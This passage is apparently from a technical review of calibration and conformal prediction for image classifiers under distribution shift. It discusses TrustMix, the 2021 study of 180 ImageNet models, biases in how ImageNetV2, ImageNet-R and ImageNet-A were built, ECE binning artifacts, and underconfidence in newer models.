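| Glass blur | 27.8% | 14.1% | 50.0% | 35.9% |
| Impulse noise | 50.2% | 11.3% | 52.3% | 36.4% |
| Shot noise | 47.0% | 11.3% | 49.2% | 39.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 50.9% | 9.6% | 54.5% | 35.9% |
| Contrast | 60.0% | 5.3% | 75.7% | 19.0% |

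A set is empty when no category is probable enough to pass the threshold. If the threshold is 30%, an image whose most likely category has a probability of 25% gets an empty set. An empty set counts as a failure of coverage, but a user can treat it as a warning that confidence has fallen. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how often there was no such warning.

By this measure, contrast is far from the worst corruption, even though coverage falls to 5.3%. Three quarters of the sets are empty, and only 19.0% are non-empty and omit the true category. Under elastic stretching, coverage is five times as high, but 57.2% of images get a non-empty set that omits the true category.

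Researchers can restore much of the coverage with unlabelled corrupted images, but the sets become very large. Correia and Louizos weight the calibration images so that their scores resemble those expected on the corrupted images. At severity 5, the two versions of their method reached 74.7% and 84.0% coverage, with sets averaging 151 and 266 of the 1,000 categories. Even with the optimal threshold in their comparison, the sets needed 339 categories to reach about 90% coverage. The main problem at that severity is that the network's probabilities contain too little information about the object for a short list to be reliable, whatever the threshold.

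Another fix in the same comparison raises the threshold when entropy is high on the new images. It reached 86.1% coverage at severity 5, but only 31.2% when category frequencies also changed.

Treating the network's own answers as true labels does not restore coverage. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) show in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* that, with their score, every set then contains at most one category, barring ties, so coverage cannot exceed accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest shift in their table, this method's coverage was 29.1% against a target of 80%, about the same as the 30.0% from an uncorrected threshold.

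Their alternative replaces the network's answer with a random category for images on which entropy is high, which raises the threshold. Coverage rose to 78.4%, with an average of 4.8 of the ten categories in each set. A threshold fitted to labelled images from the shifted data gave 80% coverage with about 5.1 categories per set, so the method's sets could not have been much smaller. But on CIFAR-100 with a mild shift, the method overshot, with 93.1% coverage and 15.2 categories per set. The threshold fitted to labelled shifted data gave 79.6% coverage with 5.8 categories per set.

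### Reducing confidence as images become less familiar

A single temperature treats familiar and strange images alike. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, propose a correction that depends on how unusual the image is. They measure the distance $D(x)$ between the network's internal features for an image and the average features of the training images, taking into account how much each feature normally varies. A small additional network $g$, built so that its output can never fall as the distance grows, turns this distance into a weight between 0 and 1:

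$$t(x) = \text{sigmoid}\bigl(-g(D(x))\bigr), \qquad \mu(x) = t(x)\,\bigl(\alpha f(x) + \beta\bigr) + \bigl(1 - t(x)\bigr)\,\mu_0$$

Here $f(x)$ are the original logits, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\mu_0$ are the average logits over the training images. The result stays close to the rescaled logits for a familiar image, where $t(x)$ is high, and approaches $\mu_0$ for a very unusual one. Before the softmax, TrustMix also shrinks each logit by an amount that depends on its estimated variance.

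Fitting TrustMix requires only clean validation images, some of which are more unusual than others. In tests on ImageNet and one non-image task, removing the most unusual validation examples typically harmed performance under shift much more than removing the same number at random.

The table gives the ECE before and after correction, on clean images and at severity 5. WideResNet, VGG and ResNet-152 are convolutional networks, while ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

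| ECE | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, VGG | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, uncorrected | 6.3% | 11.4% | 5.8% | 13.2% |
| Clean, temperature scaling | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Clean, TrustMix | 3.3% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Severity 5, uncorrected | 28.8% | 33.2% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Severity 5, temperature scaling | 22.5% | 18.5% | 10.1% | 18.3% |
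| Severity 5, TrustMix | 19.2% | 17.3% | 2.1% | 6.9% |

On CIFAR-100, TrustMix reduced the error at severity 5 by a third to a half but left a gap of 17 to 19 points. Its lead over temperature scaling was within the uncertainty from three runs. An older method, which adjusts the temperature according to how unusual an image is, did slightly better on VGG, with 16.4%.

On ImageNet, by contrast, temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but made it much worse on corrupted ones. Both networks were probably underconfident on clean images, as the network for the 2019 ad data may have been, so the fitted temperature raised their confidence. Without temperature scaling, corruption happened to bring their accuracy close to their confidence.

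TrustMix avoided most of this damage. Ziomek and colleagues write that it had or tied for the lowest ECE under shift on every data set and network. Their own table contradicts this for ResNet-152, where TrustMix had an ECE of 6.9% and the uncorrected network 4.0%. TrustMix also had a worse NLL there, 3.67 against 3.49. On ViT-B/16, TrustMix improved calibration but not the probabilities as a whole, with an NLL of 3.28 against 3.25 for the uncorrected network.

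The low ImageNet errors may also understate how miscalibrated all the methods are. Ziomek and colleagues gave each test image one randomly chosen corruption and computed a single ECE for the whole mixture. If confidence in some bin is 10 points too high on noisy images and 10 points too low on an equal number of foggy ones, the two errors cancel. The 2019 benchmark prevented this cancellation by computing the ECE separately for each corruption and severity.

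## The 2021 study of 180 ImageNet models

Most of the studies described so far compared ways of computing probabilities for one or two networks. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues instead compared networks of many designs, each with and without temperature scaling. The most accurate designs of the time were also among the best calibrated, on clean images and under shift. The team also showed that the choice of bins for the expected calibration error (ECE) can reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration.

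The released measurements cover 180 models from 16 families on 79 test sets. The test sets are clean ImageNet, the 75 corrupted copies in ImageNet-C, and three sets without artificial corruption (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A). The main comparisons cover 28 models from eight families.

| Family | Type of network | Earlier training | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolutional, from 2012 | None | 1 |
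| BiT | ResNet | Large labelled collections | 5 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional | Social-media images with hashtags | 4 |
| EfficientNet-NoisyStudent | Convolutional | Self-training on extra images | 4 |
| SimCLR | ResNet | Images without labels | 3 |
| CLIP | ResNet or transformer | Images with text | 2 |
| Vision Transformer (ViT) | Transformer | Large labelled collections | 5 |
| MLP-Mixer | Fully connected layers only | Large labelled collections | 4 |

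All of these models had their final training on ImageNet except CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the categories. The team fitted each temperature on 10,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and tested on the other 40,000. They also left the corrupted copies of those 10,000 out of the tests, so that no photograph was used for both fitting and testing.

### ImageNetV2 and the dispute over its difficulty

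ImageNetV2 is an attempt to collect the ImageNet test images a second time. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals. They showed the candidates to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, who picked out the pictures that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The task also included some original ImageNet images for comparison.

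The team made three test sets from the same candidates, each with 10,000 images, ten per category. The original images had an average selection frequency of 71%.

| How the team chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution of selection frequencies as the originals | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
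| The ten most frequently selected in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

Researchers usually use "ImageNetV2" to mean the first version. Its result was surprising because the images should have been about as hard as the originals. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Another suspected explanation was that years of tuning on the same test images had inflated the original scores. Such overfitting should have made later networks gain less on the new images, but each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.1 points on the new ones.

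Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the extra difficulty to the matching step. With only about ten workers per picture, selection frequency is a noisy measurement. Suppose a pool of candidates has 900 unclear pictures, each of which half of all workers would select, and 100 clear ones that 80% would select. On average, about 40 of the unclear pictures and 30 of the clear ones will get exactly eight votes out of ten, so most pictures with a measured frequency of 80% are unclear. In the original ImageNet, earlier filtering had already removed most unclear pictures. If that pool has 100 unclear pictures and 900 clear ones, only about 2% of those with eight votes are unclear. Pictures from the two pools can therefore have the same measured frequency but differ in true clarity.

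The team measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per picture and got 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Reweighting the new images to match the originals on these measurements cut the accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. One correction for the remaining noise cut it further to 4.6 points, and another cut it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

The new frequencies for the original images were far above the 71% that Recht and colleagues had measured, so the two experiments must have differed, perhaps in the quality of the workers. Engstrom and colleagues therefore also repeated the matching on the first team's data, using five workers per picture instead of ten. The accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

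A later explanation for the lower accuracy on ImageNetV2 concerns images with several correct labels. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) report that about 48% of ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label, compared with about 16% of the originals. Across 315 networks, accuracy was about 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 under the usual scoring, but only 0 to 11 points lower when any valid label counted as correct. However, the labels for the two sets came from different annotation projects. An earlier check of 1,000 images from each set, which they cite, found much closer shares of 34.4% and 30.0%. Much of the difference in label counts may therefore come from the annotators' methods.

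The reason accuracy falls matters less for a calibration test, because a calibrated network should be less confident about pictures that are less clear. Missing labels are a bigger problem. A network that is 95% confident in "desk" is marked wrong if the official label is "monitor", even when the picture shows both. This makes the network look more overconfident than it is, especially on test sets with more such pictures.

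### Drawings, toys and tattoos

ImageNet-R changes the style of the pictures much more. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues built it for *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) from 30,000 paintings, cartoons, origami figures, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. The original ImageNet annotators had instructions to exclude paintings and drawings, so networks trained only on ImageNet have had few examples of them. Mechanical Turk workers and then graduate students checked the labels and removed pictures with several labels.

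The categories favour objects that people like to draw. Renditions of strawberries, for example, were easier to find than renditions of radiators. The team also wanted mistakes to be obvious, so it avoided categories as similar as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of clean photographs from the 200 categories and 63.9% of the renditions.

The size of the shift also depends on a network's pretraining data. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram contains renditions, so a network trained on a billion Instagram pictures has an advantage that has little to do with handling unfamiliar styles. The same concern applies to the ResNeXt-WSL models in the 2021 study, and probably to CLIP, which was trained on a broad range of images and text. Some of the images in ImageNet-R may resemble these models' training data.

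### Photographs chosen to defeat a ResNet-50

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs, from 200 categories, that two ResNet-50 networks misclassified. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded pictures from Flickr, iNaturalist and DuckDuckGo. Each network classified ten crops of every picture. The team discarded a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. They also kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, and chose the final pictures by hand.

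They started with 81,413 dragonfly pictures, for example. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the team chose 80 of those. They estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary networks usually reach at least 90% on clean ImageNet photographs from the same categories, but DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that played no part in the filtering, classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly.

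A test set built from a network's mistakes can make that network look overconfident even if it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the network classifies 1,000 pictures with 80% confidence each and gets 800 right. On a test set of only the 200 mistakes, it would have 80% confidence and 0% accuracy. ImageNet-A is therefore a poor measure of calibration for the two networks used to build it, and is biased against any network that makes similar mistakes.

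Accuracy results provide evidence of this bias. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images had close to chance accuracy on ImageNet-A. Among better networks, ImageNet-A accuracy rose steeply with clean accuracy. ImageNetV2 accuracy followed a smooth line across all the networks. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem with language tasks in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Removing the examples that were easy for one model lowered every model's score, especially for models built on the same pretrained model. The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of filter.

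BiT and SimCLR are ResNets, so the filtering may put them at a disadvantage against Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer. Input resolution may also matter. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), enlarging the input from 224 to 320 pixels raised the ImageNet-A accuracy of four convolutional networks from 12–14% to 19–22%, perhaps because objects in its photographs tend to be small. A difference between two model families on ImageNet-A is therefore weaker evidence about their design than the same difference on ImageNetV2.

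### Scoring 200 of the 1,000 categories

The networks give probabilities for 1,000 categories, but ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A use only 200 each. Minderer and colleagues followed the usual practice of deleting the other 800 logits before the softmax. If $S$ is the set of remaining categories, the new probability of category $k$ is

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j}$$

Deleting categories makes every remaining category more probable, unless the deleted ones had zero probability. For example, suppose a network gives 50% to a deleted category, 30% to "lighthouse" and 20% to other remaining categories. After the deletion, its answer changes to "lighthouse" with 60% confidence. This corrects the answer if the picture shows a lighthouse, but otherwise the network is still wrong and more confident than before. The deletion also discards a possible warning, since a network that puts half its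 probability on irrelevant categories has probably not recognised the object.

Using only 200 categories also makes the task easier. ResNet-50's error on clean images is 23.9% with all 1,000 categories but only 7.9% on the 200 used for ImageNet-R. The 2021 study used images from all 1,000 categories both for its clean results and for fitting the temperatures. The difference between a network's ECE on clean ImageNet and its ECE on ImageNet-R therefore reflects both the new style and the smaller number of categories. Comparing two networks on ImageNet-R avoids this problem.

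### Design, size and training data

On clean images, Vision Transformers, MLP-Mixer and BiT were accurate and well calibrated compared with AlexNet and the networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017. Temperature scaling made the differences between families clearer because it removed most of the general overconfidence or underconfidence. After scaling, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT at equal accuracy, and BiT was better calibrated than SimCLR.

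More training data did not explain this. The smallest BiT model had an ECE of 1.85% after temperature scaling when its earlier training used 1.3 million images, 1.82% with 13 million and 1.85% with 300 million. Longer training reduced a larger BiT model's classification error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. Minderer and colleagues suspect that network design matters most, particularly whether the network uses convolutions. Their experiment can't isolate the effect of design, because the model families also differ in their training procedures.

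In most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images. For example, the larger of two Vision Transformers had a classification error of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, compared with 19.4% and 1.0% for the smaller one. ResNeXt-WSL was the exception, with larger models having both lower classification error and lower ECE.

The effect of model size reversed under corruption. Classification error and calibration error generally rose with severity on ImageNet-C, but more slowly for larger models, and at high severities the larger models in most families were better calibrated. This was clearest after temperature scaling. Calibration also worsened more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer than for the other families, with or without temperature scaling. In the three best families, ECE changed much less than classification error, so the loss of accuracy was probably the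 more serious practical problem for these networks.

EfficientNet-NoisyStudent models seemed to differ from the other families, because their calibration could improve as corruption became more severe. They were underconfident on clean images, an early example of a pattern researchers reported in newer image models in 2025. Corruption lowered their accuracy, bringing it closer to their confidence. After temperature scaling on clean images, their ECE rose with severity, as it did for the other families.

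The likely cause is label smoothing, which trains a network on softened targets, for instance by moving a tenth of the probability from the correct category to all categories equally. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family trained this way. The team trained another EfficientNet with several amounts of smoothing. The best amount depended on the severity of the corruption before temperature scaling, but afterward the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Smoothing had only lowered average confidence, so that it matched accuracy at a particular severity.

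### Why the 2019 benchmark found the opposite

Across model families, networks that were well calibrated on clean images also tended to be well calibrated on the shifted sets. If no other network beat a given network on both accuracy and ECE on clean ImageNet, the same was true on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. By contrast, Ovadia and colleagues had found in their 2019 benchmark that better calibration on clean images usually did not predict better calibration under shift.

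The two results are compatible because the studies varied different things. The 2019 benchmark mostly compared ways of getting probabilities from the same type of network. Temperature scaling, for instance, can improve calibration on clean images without changing the network's accuracy on noisy ones or how its logits respond to noise. Using a different architecture can change both how much accuracy falls with noise and how the logits respond.

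The 2021 study includes networks ranging from AlexNet to very large transformers, and the better networks tend to do better on every measure. A strong correlation over such a wide range does not help much in choosing between two similar networks. Within most families, clean calibration was even misleading, since larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated under strong corruption.

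Minderer and colleagues also found a strong correlation between accuracy and calibration under shift. Some correlation is expected, because random errors in a network's predictions worsen both. Also, if an overconfident network's confidence falls by only half as much as its accuracy, each point of accuracy lost widens the gap between the two by half a point.

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, give further reason not to generalise too far. They measured the calibration of 117,702 small convolutional networks, training 39,234 designs on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a low-resolution version of ImageNet. A design's calibration rank on CIFAR-10 was only weakly related to its rank on CIFAR-100, and unrelated to its rank on ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs on CIFAR-10, higher accuracy on either clean or corrupted images was associated with better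 calibration, but this relation largely disappeared when the team included less accurate designs.

These networks were trained from scratch on each data set, whereas in the 2021 study each network was trained once and then tested on changed images. The results therefore do not contradict each other, but they do mean that a design that is well calibrated on ImageNet may not be well calibrated after training on other data, such as medical scans.

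### How the number of bins can reverse a result

Wide bins bias the usual estimate of ECE downward, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Having few images per bin biases it upward, because accuracy then differs from confidence by chance, and the estimate includes those differences as calibration error.

Minderer and colleagues derived the second bias for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. In bin $i$, with $n_i$ images, let $C$ be the confidence for an image and let $A$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their means are $\gamma_i$ and $\alpha_i$, so the true gap is $\gamma_i - \alpha_i$. A test set gives only the sample means $\bar c_i$ and $\bar a_i$. The expected square of any quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so

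$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar c_i - \bar a_i)^2\bigr] = (\gamma_i - \alpha_i)^2 + \frac{1}{n_i}\Bigl(\mathbb{V}[A] + \mathbb{V}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C,A]\Bigr)$$

The last term is the bias. It cannot be negative, and it is present even if the network is perfectly calibrated. Since $A$ is either 0 or 1, its variance is $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$. If $\delta_i$ is the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers in the bin, the covariance is $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)\delta_i$. This gives

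$$\text{bias}_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\Bigl(\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)(1-2\delta_i) + \mathbb{V}[C]\Bigr)$$

The paper's lemma has $1-\delta_i$ instead of $1-2\delta_i$, but the derivation below it gives the version above. In a narrow bin, all confidences are nearly equal, so $\delta_i$ and $\mathbb{V}[C]$ are close to zero and the bias is about $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)/n_i$. This is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks toward zero as accuracy approaches 100%, so the bias is usually smaller for more accurate networks.

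If a bin holds 400 images, all with 60% confidence, and each answer has exactly a 60% chance of being right, the true gap is zero. The variance of $A$ is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, so the bias in the squared gap is $0.24/400 = 0.0006$. Its square root, 2.4 points, is the typical size of the chance difference between measured accuracy and confidence. Ordinary ECE uses the absolute gap, which here averages about 0.8 times as much, or 2.0 points, so this bin would add to the ECE as if the network were miscalibrated by 2 points.

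The table shows the same calculation for other bins. The first two rows use the 40,000 clean test images, and the others use all of ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A.

| Images and bins | Images per bin | Average false gap at 60% accuracy | Average false gap at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 images, 15 bins | 2,667 | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| 40,000 images, 100 bins | 400 | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
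| 10,000 images, 100 bins | 100 | 3.9 points | 1.7 points |
| 7,500 images, 100 bins | 75 | 4.5 points | 2.0 points |

The 2021 study used 100 bins with equal numbers of images, so part of the 1.85% ECE for the smallest BiT model is probably sampling noise. Noise adds more to the ECE on the smaller test sets. It matters little in a bin with a true gap of ten or twenty points, because chance is about as likely to reduce the absolute gap there as to increase it.

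To see how a ranking can reverse, consider two networks tested on 40,000 images. The less accurate one has a true squared ECE of 0.0002, and the variance of $C - A$ within its bins averages 0.15. The more accurate one has a true squared ECE of 0.0003 and an average variance of 0.08. With $M$ bins of equal size, the total bias is $M$ times the average variance, divided by 40,000. The table gives the square root of the squared ECE and assumes that the bins are narrow enough to hide no error.

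| Invented example | Less accurate network | More accurate network |
|---|---|---|
| True calibration error | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Expected with 15 bins | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Expected with 100 bins | 2.4% | 2.2% |

The less accurate network is better calibrated, but with 100 bins it appears worse. Minderer and colleagues found this reversal in real BiT models that differed in size and pretraining. After temperature scaling, the models' ECE rose or fell almost linearly with classification error, depending on the number of bins. By choosing the number of bins, a researcher could have used the same predictions to argue that accuracy improves calibration or that it harms it.

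The team therefore looked at ECE and accuracy together. Changing the number of bins could swap the order of two models on ECE, but it rarely changed which models had no rival that beat them on both measures. The team also checked the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, which need no bins. Because both depend heavily on accuracy, they subtracted the part predicted by a linear fit on classification error. The differences between families remained similar. These results support the main comparison between families, but small ECE differences within a family deserve little weight.

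### Accuracy or calibration when a person can take over

A hospital may have to choose between a more accurate network and a better calibrated one. Minderer and colleagues compared such pairs in selective prediction, where the network defers its least confident cases to a person. If $r$ is the share of images it defers and $e(r)$ is the share of all images that it answers wrongly, the average cost per image is

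$$\text{cost} = r\,c_{\text{defer}} + e(r)\,c_{\text{error}}$$

In the main comparison, the larger BiT model had a classification error 8 points lower than the smaller one, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. The larger model had a lower total cost at every tested ratio of the two costs, as long as the networks deferred no more than about 70% of the images. Comparisons within other model families gave similar results on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R. The team also compared a ResNeXt-WSL model with a Vision Transformer whose ECE was 3 points lower but whose classification error was 3 points higher. The ResNeXt-WSL model still had the lower total cost in most practical settings.

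Minderer and colleagues conclude that, for these families and costs, a user should always choose the most accurate network. However, calibration can have little effect on this comparison, because both networks defer the same share of images. The cost of deferral is therefore the same for both, and they can differ only in how many of the remaining images they get wrong. That number depends on accuracy and on how well confidence ranks the images, not on calibration.

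Calibration matters more if the hospital sets the threshold from the costs. A network should answer when the expected cost of an error is below the cost of deferral, which means when

$$(1-\hat p)\,c_{\text{error}} < c_{\text{defer}}$$

If an error is ten times as bad as a deferral, the network should defer to a physician when its confidence is below 90%. Suppose an overconfident network gives 100 scans a confidence of 92% but gets only 80 right. It answers all of them, and its 20 errors are as bad as 200 deferrals, twice as bad as sending all 100 scans to a physician. With labelled scans from the same hospital, one could notice the overconfidence and raise the threshold. After an unexpected shift, the hospital may have no such labels, in which case it can rely only on the stated confidence.

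## The 2025 finding that newer image models begin underconfident

The networks studied when calibration became a popular subject in 2017 were overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer image models were underconfident on clean photographs, and that their expected calibration error (ECE) fell as the photographs became more corrupted. This revises the trend that Minderer and colleagues reported in 2021, in which the most accurate designs were also among the best calibrated.

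The study compares six models, all of which finished training on the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories. "Full ImageNet" in the table means the larger collection, with about 21,000 categories.

| Model | Group | Type | Earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Older | Convolutional | None |
| ViT-B/16 | Older | Transformer | Full ImageNet |
| Swin-S3-B | Older | Transformer | None |
| ConvNeXt-B | Newer | Convolutional, with ideas from transformers | Full ImageNet |
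| BEiT-B/16 | Newer | Transformer | Full ImageNet, partly by filling in hidden parts of images |
| EVA-S/14 | Newer | Transformer | Full ImageNet, by filling in hidden parts of images |

Hekler and colleagues set aside a random tenth of the ImageNet validation images for recalibration and tested on the rest. They also tested on 95 corrupted sets (all 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C at five severities), leaving out corrupted copies of the images they had set aside. They used ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A as natural shifts.

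On clean images, ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer (ViT) was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Across the six models, lower classification error went with higher calibration error. The pattern was the same with 25 or 50 bins instead of 15, so it is probably not an artifact of binning, which can reverse a ranking. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 76.8%, or 9.4 points below its accuracy.

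### Why calibration error can fall under corruption

Let $g$ be a model's mean confidence minus its accuracy on clean images, so that a negative $g$ means underconfidence. After a shift, the gap is

$$g_{\text{shifted}} = g + (\text{accuracy lost} - \text{confidence lost})$$

Accuracy usually falls by more than confidence, so the term in brackets is usually positive. A model that starts out calibrated or overconfident then becomes more overconfident. In an underconfident model, the same change first offsets the underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues explain their result this way.

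The invented example below has three models with the same accuracy. Models A and B both lose one point of confidence for every two points of accuracy they lose, but B's confidence starts ten points lower. Model C gives 66% confidence to every image.

| Invented example | Clean | Mild corruption | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all three models | 86% | 78% | 66% | 46% |
| Confidence of A | 86% | 82% | 76% | 66% |
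| Confidence of B | 76% | 72% | 66% | 56% |
| Confidence of C | 66% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Gap for A | 0 | +4 | +10 | +20 |
| Gap for B | −10 | −6 | 0 | +10 |
| Gap for C | −20 | −12 | 0 | +20 |

A falling ECE is not evidence that a model detects the shift. From clean images to medium corruption, B's calibration error falls from 10 points to zero while A's rises from zero to 10, even though both models respond the same way. C's error falls fastest, although its confidence does not respond to the corruption.

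B's confidence matches its accuracy at medium corruption, so anyone who has only such images can rely on it on average. But B becomes overconfident when the corruption is more severe. In general, if a model starts $u$ points underconfident and its accuracy then falls by $d$ points more than its confidence, the gap becomes $|d-u|$. This is smaller than the original gap until $d$ reaches $2u$, which would be about 19 points for ConvNeXt.

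Real shifts can be that large. Suppose a model starts 9.4 points underconfident and reacts to corruption like the ResNet-50 that Su and colleagues tested, losing about 30 points of accuracy and 18.6 of confidence. It would end up about 2 points overconfident, with a much lower ECE. If it instead reacted as that network did to unfamiliar subtypes, losing only 11 points of confidence, its ECE would barely change, even though it would go from 9.4 points underconfident to almost 10 points overconfident.

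### Signed calibration error

ECE can't distinguish these cases because it ignores the direction of each gap. Signed calibration error, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, shows the direction, but overconfidence in some bins can cancel underconfidence in others. It should therefore accompany ECE, not replace it. The two numbers together give the size of each part. If $O$ is the contribution of the overconfident bins to the ECE and $U$ that of the underconfident ones, then the ECE is $O+U$ and the signed error is $O-U$, so

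$$O = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{ECE} + \text{signed error}), \qquad U = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{ECE} - \text{signed error})$$

A model with an ECE of 10 points and a signed error of −6 has 8 points of underconfidence and 2 of overconfidence. Some recent work, including *Beyond Accuracy* for satellite images, already reports the sign.

Even the signed error is an average over different images. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example with two pictures and a system that accepts answers with at least 80% confidence. The classifier is right about both clean pictures, with 90% and 60% confidence. After the pictures are altered, it is right about one with 60% confidence and wrong about the other with 80%. If the wrong answer belongs to the picture that originally had 90%, an accepted correct answer has become an accepted error. If it belongs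 to the other picture, the system now rejects a correct answer that it used to accept. Accuracy and mean confidence are the same in both cases, so one has to match each altered picture with its original to tell them apart.

Wei and colleagues also used this matching to predict failures. They took images that a classifier got right when clean and ranked them by the average probability it gave the true category on corrupted copies. They then checked which images it got wrong when rephotographed from a screen or a print. Averaged over 44 classifiers, the 20% of images with the lowest average probability contained 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. When images were ranked by confidence on the clean version instead, the lowest 20% contained 58% and 36%. A model's response to corruption therefore gives some information about individual images,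 which an average gap cannot show.

### Training methods that could cause underconfidence

Label smoothing is an obvious suspect, since Minderer and colleagues had already linked it to underconfidence in one family of models. If smoothing spreads a share $\varepsilon$ of the target equally over all $K$ categories, and the true probabilities for an image are $q_k$, the forecast that minimizes the training loss is

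$$p_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,q_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 categories, a network that should be 86.2% confident on average would be only 77.6% confident. This gap of 8.6 points is close to ConvNeXt's 9.4. The calculation assumes that the network otherwise learns the true probabilities, but real networks often overfit, which raises their confidence. It shows only that a common amount of smoothing is enough to cause a gap of this size.

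Mixup and CutMix have a similar effect. CutMix pastes part of one picture into another and divides the label as mixup does. With both methods, the network often trains on targets well below 100% but then classifies unmixed pictures.

Strong regularization, such as a large penalty on the weights, can lower confidence by keeping the logits small. Even slightly smaller logits can make an ImageNet model noticeably underconfident. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the top logit must exceed the others by about 9.1 to give 90% confidence, if the others are equal. Shrinking all the logits by a tenth reduces that confidence to 78%.

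Hekler and colleagues did not test these causes separately, and their six models differ in many ways. The amount of pretraining data can't be the whole explanation, because the older ViT and ConvNeXt were both trained on the full ImageNet collection. In his 2026 talk *Leveraging Calibrated Uncertainty Estimates for Biomedical Applications*, Buettner described a larger follow-up with more than 1,000 vision models. He attributed the differences to the training recipe rather than the architecture, and said that aggressive augmentation and large-scale pretraining both increase underconfidence.

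Results from other groups fit this view. Su and colleagues trained a small ConvNeXt from random starting weights on four data sets, and it was overconfident on familiar subtypes in all four, by about 4 to 12 points. The ConvNeXt design therefore does not produce underconfidence by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that a ResNet and a DenseNet, both older designs, were underconfident on chest X-rays at the source hospital.

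Some initial underconfidence may be useful if a developer expects a shift. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that combining label smoothing with entropy regularization, which rewards a network for spreading out its probabilities, gave the best-calibrated raw probabilities under natural shifts. The cancellation described above could explain this, since both methods lower confidence in advance.

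### Recalibration can remove a useful error

Hekler and colleagues recalibrated the models on clean images in four ways. The first two were temperature scaling and a variant that mixes the rescaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for every category. The other two, isotonic regression and spline calibration, fit a flexible curve that converts the model's confidence into a corrected one.

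On clean images, recalibration reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016, well below ViT's 0.038 without recalibration. Under strong corruption, recalibration could worsen calibration, raising EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5.

In the invented example, recalibrating model B on clean images raises its confidence by ten points, which turns it into model A. Its error then falls from 10 points to zero on clean images and from 6 to 4 under mild corruption, but rises from zero to 10 under medium corruption and from 10 to 20 under strong corruption. If recalibration raises confidence by the same $u$ points on all images, it helps only when $d$ is below $u/2$. ConvNeXt would reach that limit when its accuracy had fallen about 5 points more than its confidence. This is only a rough guide, because real recalibration methods don't raise confidence equally on all images.

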